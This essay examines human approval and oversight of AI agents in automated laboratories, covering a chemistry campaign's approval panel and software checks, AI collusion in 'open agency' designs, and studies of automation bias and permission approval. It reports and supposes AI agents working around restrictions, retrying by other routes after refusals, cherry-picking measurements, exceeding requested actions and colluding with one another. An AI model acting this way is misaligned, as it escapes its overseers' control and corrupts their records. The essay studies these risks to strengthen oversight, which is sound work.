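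Most organisations still let AI agents do little without human intervention. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of agents in everyday use, in which most took only a handful of steps before a person intervened. Some laboratories allow agents much more autonomy. Bauer, Whalen and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, gave an agent brief instructions for studying an extremely thin semiconductor. It planned the measurements, operated the low-temperature instruments for up to six days and wrote a final report.

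### Approving a whole campaign with one click

In a self-driving laboratory, software uses each result to choose the next experiment. King traces such laboratories to Eve, a drug-screening robot that followed Adam. In the chemistry system that Liu and colleagues described in November 2026, a language model makes these choices within limits that a person approves first.

The team wanted to know how best to turn a simple chemical, *p*-toluidine, into an azo compound, a type of molecule used in dyes. The agent proposed testing six oxidant systems in four amounts, and chemists reviewed the design. People then mixed the reactions by hand in 28 small wells, including four controls. The agent's job was to choose a well, have an instrument separate the mixture and identify its molecules, interpret the result and choose the next well.

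The agent drafted the limits from the researcher's requirements. A panel with Approve and Deny buttons then appeared in the chat, showing:

- the wells that the agent could measure
- the objective
- the maximum number of injections, where one injection is one measurement of one sample
- the measurement method, which software had already checked against what the instrument could do.

The campaign can't start until the researcher clicks Approve. After that, the agent needs no further permission for measurements inside the limits. If the researcher clicks Deny, the plan stays a draft, and the agent can revise it and ask again.

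These limits suit an approver who couldn't judge each choice. There are over three million ways to pick 20 of the 28 wells, and she approves all of them at once. But people had stopped the reactions before measuring began, so even the worst choice would only waste some instrument time.

One weakness of the panel is that the agent writes its own limits. As with a proposer's list of its own assumptions, the approver may not notice what is missing, such as a rule on when the agent may repeat a measurement.

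### What the software refused

The language model never commands the instrument directly. One program checks each request against the approved limits, and another confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the right project. A program on the instrument's own computer then checks that the method is on a permitted list and that the instrument is free.

During the campaign, the agent called its software tools 465 times, and the checks refused or delayed 12 calls. Only one refusal was clearly about permission. The agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had turned on a separate "agent execution" switch, so the software blocked it, and the agent posted the request for the researcher to review. Most of the others prevented mix-ups, such as measuring a well already in the queue.

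No request used an unapproved method, and the agent stayed within its budget. This is reassuring about the agent, but it means the campaign hardly tested the most important checks. A tougher test would use a program that deliberately requested forbidden wells and methods.

Where each check runs also matters. In Liu and colleagues' design, the program closest to the language model enforces the injection budget and the list of wells. The instrument's computer checks only the method, the queue and the instrument's state, so if the first program failed, nothing downstream would count the injections. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had sometimes worked around restrictions during evaluations and internal use. That is a good reason to enforce limits in software that the model can't change.

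The two gaps in the chemistry campaign did not result from the agent disobeying instructions. The "agent execution" switch also permits single injections outside any campaign, and the agent made 11 of these before the researcher approved the limits. Including one test of pure solvent, 12 of the 32 injections fell outside the approved count.

The other gap appeared about 20 minutes after approval, when the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The panel had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign's record without approval. This did no harm, since the researcher wanted the extra measurements. But scientists often change their plans, and they will bypass the approval step if amending an approval is harder.

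### How well the agent used its freedom

At one point the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. If each measurement had needed approval, the instrument would probably have been idle for most of that time.

The agent found that potassium permanganate worked best, with every other oxidant giving less than a tenth as much product. A separate analysis of the same data gave the same result, and three chemists thought the agent had identified the product correctly.

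The agent ended up measuring every well, so the campaign couldn't show whether the agent chose wells sensibly. To test this, Liu and colleagues replayed the stored data, releasing each measurement only when the agent asked for it. In all 14 replays that allowed eight or more injections, the agent found the best well, typically around the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for random choice. Random choice is easy to beat, and all the replays used the same plate of reactions. Nobody compared the agent with a chemist, so the replays don't show whether an approver would gain or lose by handing over these choices.

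The injection limit affected how the agent searched. In the single replay that allowed 28 injections, enough for every well, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only on the 21st. An approver who sets a high limit may get a more thorough survey but wait longer for the answer.

Nobody used the emergency stop during the real campaign. It is designed to block new measurements but let a running one finish, which is fine for a measurement that takes minutes but would not be fine for an overheating reaction. The checks also don't assess danger, so they would let through a hazardous mixture that an approver had approved by mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical-safety check before approval. They also want the agent to choose which reactions to prepare next, which would make the worst case much more serious than wasted instrument time.

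### Separate systems to propose, evaluate and act

In the chemistry laboratory, the same agent drafts the limits, chooses the measurements and interprets the results. In 2023, Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued for dividing such work among several AI systems. In what he calls an "open agency", some systems propose plans, others evaluate them, people choose among them, and further systems carry out the chosen plan. Construction works in a similar way when an architect designs a building, an engineer checks the design, the client approves it and a contractor builds it.

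As in a debate, comparing rival plans can help the approver notice assumptions she would otherwise have missed. The system that carries out the plan also has no authority to redesign it, so it must report any surprising result to her.

One objection is that the parts may act together as a single agent. The evaluators could judge a plan leniently because they share the planner's aims, and the system that carries it out could fill in the details as the planner intended. The approver would then mistake one opinion for several independent ones. Critics also argue that any part capable of planning important research may be dangerous on its own, so dividing up the work doesn't remove the problem.

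Drexler replies that more participants make collusion harder. Large human conspiracies tend to fail because somebody defects, and designers can make collusion harder still by deliberately making AI systems different from one another. He thinks this diversity can almost guarantee that the systems will fail to align with each other. His argument is about collusion, so it doesn't require any of the systems to be weak.

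As with a second adviser, the benefit depends on how different the systems are. Suppose a scheme needs six systems to stay silent, and each has a 70% chance of doing so. If their choices are independent, the scheme succeeds about 12% of the time. If all six are copies of one model, they may all make the same choice, and the chance could be close to 70%. Co-Scientist's agents, which share one model, are closer to the second case. The approver also has to understand the warning, and one who can't follow the plan may not be able to tell a real alarm from ordinary criticism.

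A commenter on *the open agency model* suggested running AI systems in short sessions and clearing their working memory after each one. This would make a long conspiracy harder because the systems would have fewer chances to build on earlier messages. The chemistry agent starts each turn by rereading saved records instead of relying on its earlier conversation. Those records include its own notes, but people can read them too.

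### Connecting Co-Scientist to a furnace

Google's Co-Scientist system produced a ranked list of hypotheses, and physical experiments began only when a scientist chose one and tested it. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) changed this by connecting the system to a semi-automated reactor that grows thin materials from hot gases.

They asked for a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin, layered materials. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the usual method uses harmful etching, and the new recipe took 25 rounds of human feedback. The reactor produced a layered material that resembled the target, but the team has not yet confirmed its atomic structure. The system also took minutes to adapt recipes for three ultra-thin semiconductors to the laboratory's equipment, and all three grew on the first attempt.

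The amount of human control varied by field. According to TechFeed, people led the materials work and collaborated with the system in biology, where it predicted how engineered bacteria would spread. In computer science, the system worked autonomously and found a way of combining model outputs that beat six leading models on tests of medical advice. This pattern fits King's suggestion that oversight should depend on how bad and how reversible an error would be. But a program that gives medical advice can hurt people after its release, even if nothing dangerous happens during its development.

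After 25 rounds of feedback, the person has helped design the experiment she is being asked to approve. Her suggestions probably improve it, but she may be less inclined to reject a plan she helped write. Someone who took no part in those rounds should make the final decision on a dangerous experiment.

By October, Google had agents that designed molecules, tested them with laboratory robots and used the results in the next design, according to Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*. 张 (2026) explains in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a Chinese news report on the project, that software called VERID checks the robots' instructions. VERID keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including the position of the robot arm and the amount of liquid in each well. Before sending an instruction, it looks for problems such as a collision or an attempt to draw liquid from an empty well. The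 system can revise its own plan in response to a result, but it must first check the equipment and samples again.

People still review the molecular sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots, and Google calls the system a research prototype. Its checks can establish whether the robot can do something safely, but not whether the experiment is a good one. In one search for molecules that attach to the protein myoglobin, the system appeared to find better candidates, but a comparison with controls showed that they didn't really recognise the protein. This mistake could have occurred even if the robot had followed every instruction perfectly.

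### How work escapes its approval

Work can drift away from the approved plan through small changes that each seem reasonable. Suppose the antibiotic laboratory lets its robot change the dose by up to 5% from one run to the next. The dose could more than quadruple over 30 runs. If the robot also regrows the survivors each time, an experiment on dormancy could gradually become one that breeds resistance. Comparing each run only with the previous one would not reveal this drift, so the software should compare each dose with the one the approver originally accepted. It should also limit how many times the robot can regrow the same bacteria.

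The physical work can differ from what was approved even when the instructions haven't changed. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences*, a 2026 preprint, warns of contamination, sample mix-ups and unnoticed failures. A command log won't reveal these because it records only the instructions the software sent. In the chemistry campaign, people had added a known amount of a reference substance to the reactions. When its signal was missing from two wells, the agent flagged a probable failure in transferring the samples. Without the reference substance, those wells might have looked like failed reactions.

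If the approved wording is vague, a machine can follow it and still do something the approver never meant. A request for "the most effective oxidant" is ambiguous, like the instruction to incubate yeast "overnight". In the dye experiment, some oxidants used up nearly all the starting chemical but made little of the product. An agent that measured effectiveness by how much starting chemical disappeared would have chosen a poor one. Liu and colleagues avoided this in their replays by telling the agent to look for product formation. An approver can catch such ambiguities by asking two people, or two different AI systems, to turn the approved text into exact settings. If the settings differ, the wording needs to be clarified before anything runs.

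Approval often doesn't cover analysis, because analysis uses no materials. The agent's measurements of the dye had an uncertainty of about 13%. If an agent measured every sample twice and kept only the higher value, it would exaggerate the results by about 7% on average, without breaking any rule about methods or wells. To guard against this, the replays had a written rule that let the agent repeat a measurement only if the signal from the reference substance was too weak. Without such a rule, the problem shows up as repeats that cluster around disappointing results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that even a system that follows a protocol, measures correctly and draws a consistent conclusion can overlook another explanation or ask the wrong question.

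Follow-up questions can take over a laboratory even faster. If every experiment leads to two more, and the system may run those without approval, one approved experiment becomes 15 after three rounds, and nobody has approved the other 14. Each may be a sensible response to the one before, but the approver no longer decides what the laboratory studies. She could detect this by checking how much instrument time goes to questions a person chose. To prevent it, she could make each approval expire after a set number of experiments or whenever the question changes. A counter can enforce the first rule, but the second requires someone to notice the change.

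## Testing whether approval changes anything

Software can restrict a laboratory robot to the experiments that an approver accepted. But if she accepts every proposal, the robot runs the same experiments it would have run without her. Her approval improves the research only if she rejects some proposals and those are worse than the ones she accepts.

### Four conditions

Approval is meaningful when four things are true:

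- The approver refuses bad proposals more often than sound ones.
- She can refuse at a cost she can bear.
- She has enough time and information to decide.
- People and machines obey her when she refuses.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list. An overseer needs the power to avert a risk, knowledge of when and how to use that power, enough self-control to act, and a desire to reduce the risk. The last requirement is easy to overlook. An approver whose bonus depends on how many experiments the laboratory runs may approve one that she knows is flawed and has the authority to stop.

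A stricter standard, meaningful human control, has two parts, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls tracking and tracing. Tracking means the system's behaviour responds to a person's reasons. Tracing means the behaviour leads back to a person who understood it and could have influenced it. An approver who can't follow a proposal might still provide tracking if the laboratory drops whatever she objects to, but she can't provide tracing.

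An AI agent can fail to obey an approver without openly defying them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give AI agents permission to act, one person described refusing several requests and watching the agent try another approach. They could no longer tell whether it respected the boundary they had tried to set. A laboratory agent that can't get permission for one reagent might similarly order another that does the same job.

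### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as amended, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

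The Union postponed these duties in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Act exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, so Article 14 would probably not cover most laboratory proposers even then.

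As a standard for laboratories to copy, Article 14 is strong on informing overseers and giving them the power to intervene, but it sets no minimum for how often they must catch errors. A provider could train its users and install a stop button without ever finding out whether they press it at the right time. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticise how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. A builder can warn users about the bias, but an employer usually decides how many cases they review in an hour and what happens to them if they refuse.

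A more basic objection is that people cannot do the oversight asked of them. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) after surveying 41 such policies. As a result, he argued, the policies make flawed algorithms look legitimate and let agencies and vendors avoid blame. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the decision. A laboratory that followed this advice would test its approvers before relying on them.

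### How far people follow a wrong machine

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

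Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six imaginary patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Those offered error-free advice scored 84.9%, while those offered advice with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them were about 23 percentage points lower.

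Because both groups had AI advice, the trial can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice. It also had no untrained group, so it can't rule out that the course helped. Still, the trial is a reason not to rely on awareness alone, as Article 14 partly does.

Some evidence is more favourable to approvers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. A scientist deciding how to spend her own laboratory's money may therefore be more careful than those workers, though the mammogram experiment shows that this is not guaranteed.

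The design of the approval form also affects what people reject. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Workers who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference.

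A form that requires reasons only for a refusal will probably push approvers towards yes in the same way. Requiring a reason for either decision would remove the imbalance but would take more work.

The workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of emissions reporting rules to spot. An approver who can't follow a proposal is likely to show the same pattern, finding a wrong unit in a table but missing a wrong assumption behind the experiment.

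### A 97% approval rate

The largest body of evidence on how people handle frequent approval requests comes from programmers who use AI agents, because these agents request permission all day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests.

That figure alone doesn't show that the users reviewed requests poorly, because it leaves out which requests they refused. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A user who refuses those ten and 20 harmless ones approves 97%. So does a user who refuses 30 at random, even though that stops less than one dangerous request on average. A user who refused only the ten dangerous requests would have an even higher approval rate, 99%.

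Anthropic therefore also measured how often people catch a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

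Tired testers refused 5% of clearly dangerous commands, hardly more than the 3% of all requests that ordinary users refuse. The comparison is rough because the groups differ. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was using the study to promote an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, 5% is so low that only a very large correction would make human approval look like useful protection.

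Other evidence connects repeated requests with careless approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompts showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Such reports can't show how often approval prevented damage, because those cases go unreported.

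People reject more often when they review something larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This may mean that they read plans more carefully, but users often reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so a low approval rate, like a high one, is weak evidence of how carefully people review.

To judge an approver, we need to know how often she refuses bad requests and how often she refuses sound ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured both. In the study, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an office agent's requests, half of which broke the user's original instructions. In one example, the agent asks to send an approved auditor a file containing raw data that the user had said not to share. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

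| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests refused | Sound requests refused | Difference (points) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 36.7 | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 46.7 | 23.4 |
| Details, original instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 55.0 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 61.7 | 33.2 |

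An approver who refused at random would have a difference of about zero. More information clearly helped, though it roughly doubled the time per decision. The extra benefit of the summary could be due to chance. Half of all requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than an approver who sees one bad proposal a year.

An approver's sense of control is a poor substitute for these measurements. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved or rejected each action themselves blocked 59.6% of these excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

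Another group first set standing rules for whether the assistant could take four kinds of action freely, only after asking, or never. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, but felt as much in control as the other groups did. Some of them may have been happy with an action they hadn't requested, since most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. That explanation is less convincing for permanently deleting an old file.

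### Planting flaws among real proposals

A laboratory can run a similar test on its own approvers. Someone outside the approval process takes real proposals and writes two versions of each, one sound and one with a serious flaw, such as the one-day colony count. The laboratory assigns the versions at random to different approvers. Software blocks every test proposal after the decision, so nobody carries it out. If the flaw is a danger, the proposal should leave out any detail that would help someone cause harm.

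Suppose the antibiotic laboratory's approver stops 12 of 20 planted flaws, or 60%. With so few tests, the 95% interval runs from roughly 39% to 78%, so she might miss most flaws or catch more than three-quarters of them. With 100 planted flaws and the same success rate, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 69%.

Even a precise 60% would mean nothing if she also stopped 60% of sound proposals. Compare two approvers who each review 20 flawed and 40 sound proposals:

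| | Approver A | Approver B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proposals refused | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Sound proposals refused | 24 of 40 (60%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Difference in refusal rates | 0 points | 40 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | −25 to 24 points | 14 to 60 points |
| Flawed share of what she approves, if 10% of real proposals are flawed | 10% | 5.3% |

Refusing 60% of proposals at random would work as well as Approver A and take no one's time. Approver B nearly halves the share of flawed experiments but refuses one in five sound proposals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a flawed experiment does.

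*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time that AI drafting saves, warns that planted flaws can overstate how well reviewers detect natural errors. A person who writes a flaw into a proposal usually writes one that people can recognise, while an AI's own mistakes may be stranger.

The number of planted flaws matters too, because people look harder when they expect to find something. In simulated reviews, *Counting the Bandages* compared reviewers who knew that 30% of drafts contained errors with reviewers who believed the figure was 3%. The first group looked something up in all 40 of its reviews, while the second looked nothing up in 29 of its 40, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of cases. A laboratory should therefore mix only a few test proposals in with many real ones, even though collecting 20 results may then take many months. It should tell approvers that tests occur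 without saying when.

### What happened to the rejected proposals

Planted flaws test whether an approver notices known mistakes. To find out whether she recognises promising research, the laboratory also has to carry out some proposals that she rejected. It should choose these at random, excluding any she rejected as dangerous, and the people who judge the results should not know which proposals she rejected.

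The same experiments can compare her with a lottery. Suppose she funds five of 30 proposals in each round, and over time 30% of her choices succeed, compared with 18% of a random sample of her rejections. A lottery would have picked from both groups in proportion to their size, so its success rate would have been

(5 × 30% + 25 × 18%) / 30 = 20%

Her choices therefore produce an average of 1.5 successful experiments, instead of 1, in each round of five. The laboratory can compare that gain with her salary and the time she spends reading.

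Getting a reliable answer takes many rounds. If the laboratory gives one of its five places to a rejected proposal in each round, it has only 20 results after 20 rounds. If four of those succeed, the true success rate of rejected proposals could be between about 8% and 42%, a range that includes her own 30%. As with testing randomly chosen hypotheses, several laboratories may have to pool their results. In clinical trials, running proposals that the experts expect to fail would also be unfair to the patients.

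Testing approvers with reworded proposals takes much less work, because nobody has to carry anything out. The laboratory can give an approver a proposal she has seen before, with the same science in longer or more confident prose, or with a human name in place of the AI's. The test needs a control, because people also change their minds about identical text. Suppose she reverses her decision on six of 50 proposals that she sees again unchanged, and on 15 of 50 that a model has rewritten. Wording would then account for about nine of the 15 reversals. If she also approves a proposal after someone has changed the five-day count to a one-day count without telling her, she is responding more to the prose than to the experiment.

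The laboratory should also check whether refusals have any effect. An approver can refuse a few harmless proposals as a test, while an auditor looks through purchase orders and instrument records to see whether the work happens anyway. The auditor can also ask what became of people who refused important projects. If they all moved to other jobs, the next approver will know that and may be less willing to refuse.

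### A formality that shifts the blame

Critics of approval without understanding argue that it moves responsibility to the approver without reducing danger. She chose neither the proposer nor the pace of work, and may have had only a minute to decide, but her signature makes her the obvious person to blame. Approval can even increase the danger, because a laboratory that would never let an AI choose experiments alone may let it do so on the grounds that "a human approves everything", even though that human refuses only one in 20 dangerous requests. This applies Green's argument about government algorithms to research.

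Defenders of approval can reply that the critics' argument applies only to approval that fails the tests, and that some approval passes. In Yan's study, the people who decided on every action blocked well over half of the excessive ones. Hossain and colleagues found that better information widened the gap between refusals of bad requests and refusals of sound ones. But a laboratory can give this reply only if it has results of its own. Without them, it is safer to assume that the critics' description is right, and a person's signature at the end is no reason to relax another safeguard.

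### A veto on purposes and dangers

Approval might still matter where it needs less expertise. An approver can refuse a project because of its aim, or because the laboratory's containment is inadequate for the organism, without predicting any result. On this view, her poor record at predicting which experiments will succeed doesn't matter, because choosing purposes and ruling out dangers was always the more important part of her job.

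This is the most persuasive case for an approver who can't judge the science, but it holds only if the proposal reveals its purpose and danger. Several experiments that each look harmless can add up to a dangerous one, just as an ordinary file sent to an approved auditor can contain forbidden data. Hossain and colleagues found that when a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests, with or without a summary of the consequence.

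Reviewers who know enough to recognize a danger can also miss it through inattention. Anthropic's testers were professionals looking at clearly dangerous commands, and they still approved 86% of them. A human veto is therefore more likely to work on a few large decisions, such as which organisms and aims the laboratory will never accept, than on a stream of small ones.

### A pause and a record

Requiring approval can help even if the approver never refuses a proposal and doesn't understand what she approves. The work has to wait for her, and during the wait a colleague may object or someone may discover that an earlier experiment was contaminated. If a robot runs 40 experiments a day, requiring daily approval gives people a chance to stop a mistake before it spoils a second day's work. The approval also records who agreed to what, which investigators need after an accident.

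A timer and a log could provide the same pause and record as a human approver. Software can hold every experiment for 24 hours, notify the staff and save the plan, without a token human approval. The pause helps only if somebody uses it, and it can delay results that patients are waiting for. An approver adds something to the timer if she reads the proposal, or if other people know whom to call with a concern.

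If an approver signs a proposal without reading it, her signature makes the record worse, because it suggests that a person considered the risk when nobody did. A useful record would include the exact text she saw, how long she had it open, why she approved it and which other proposals she refused that month.
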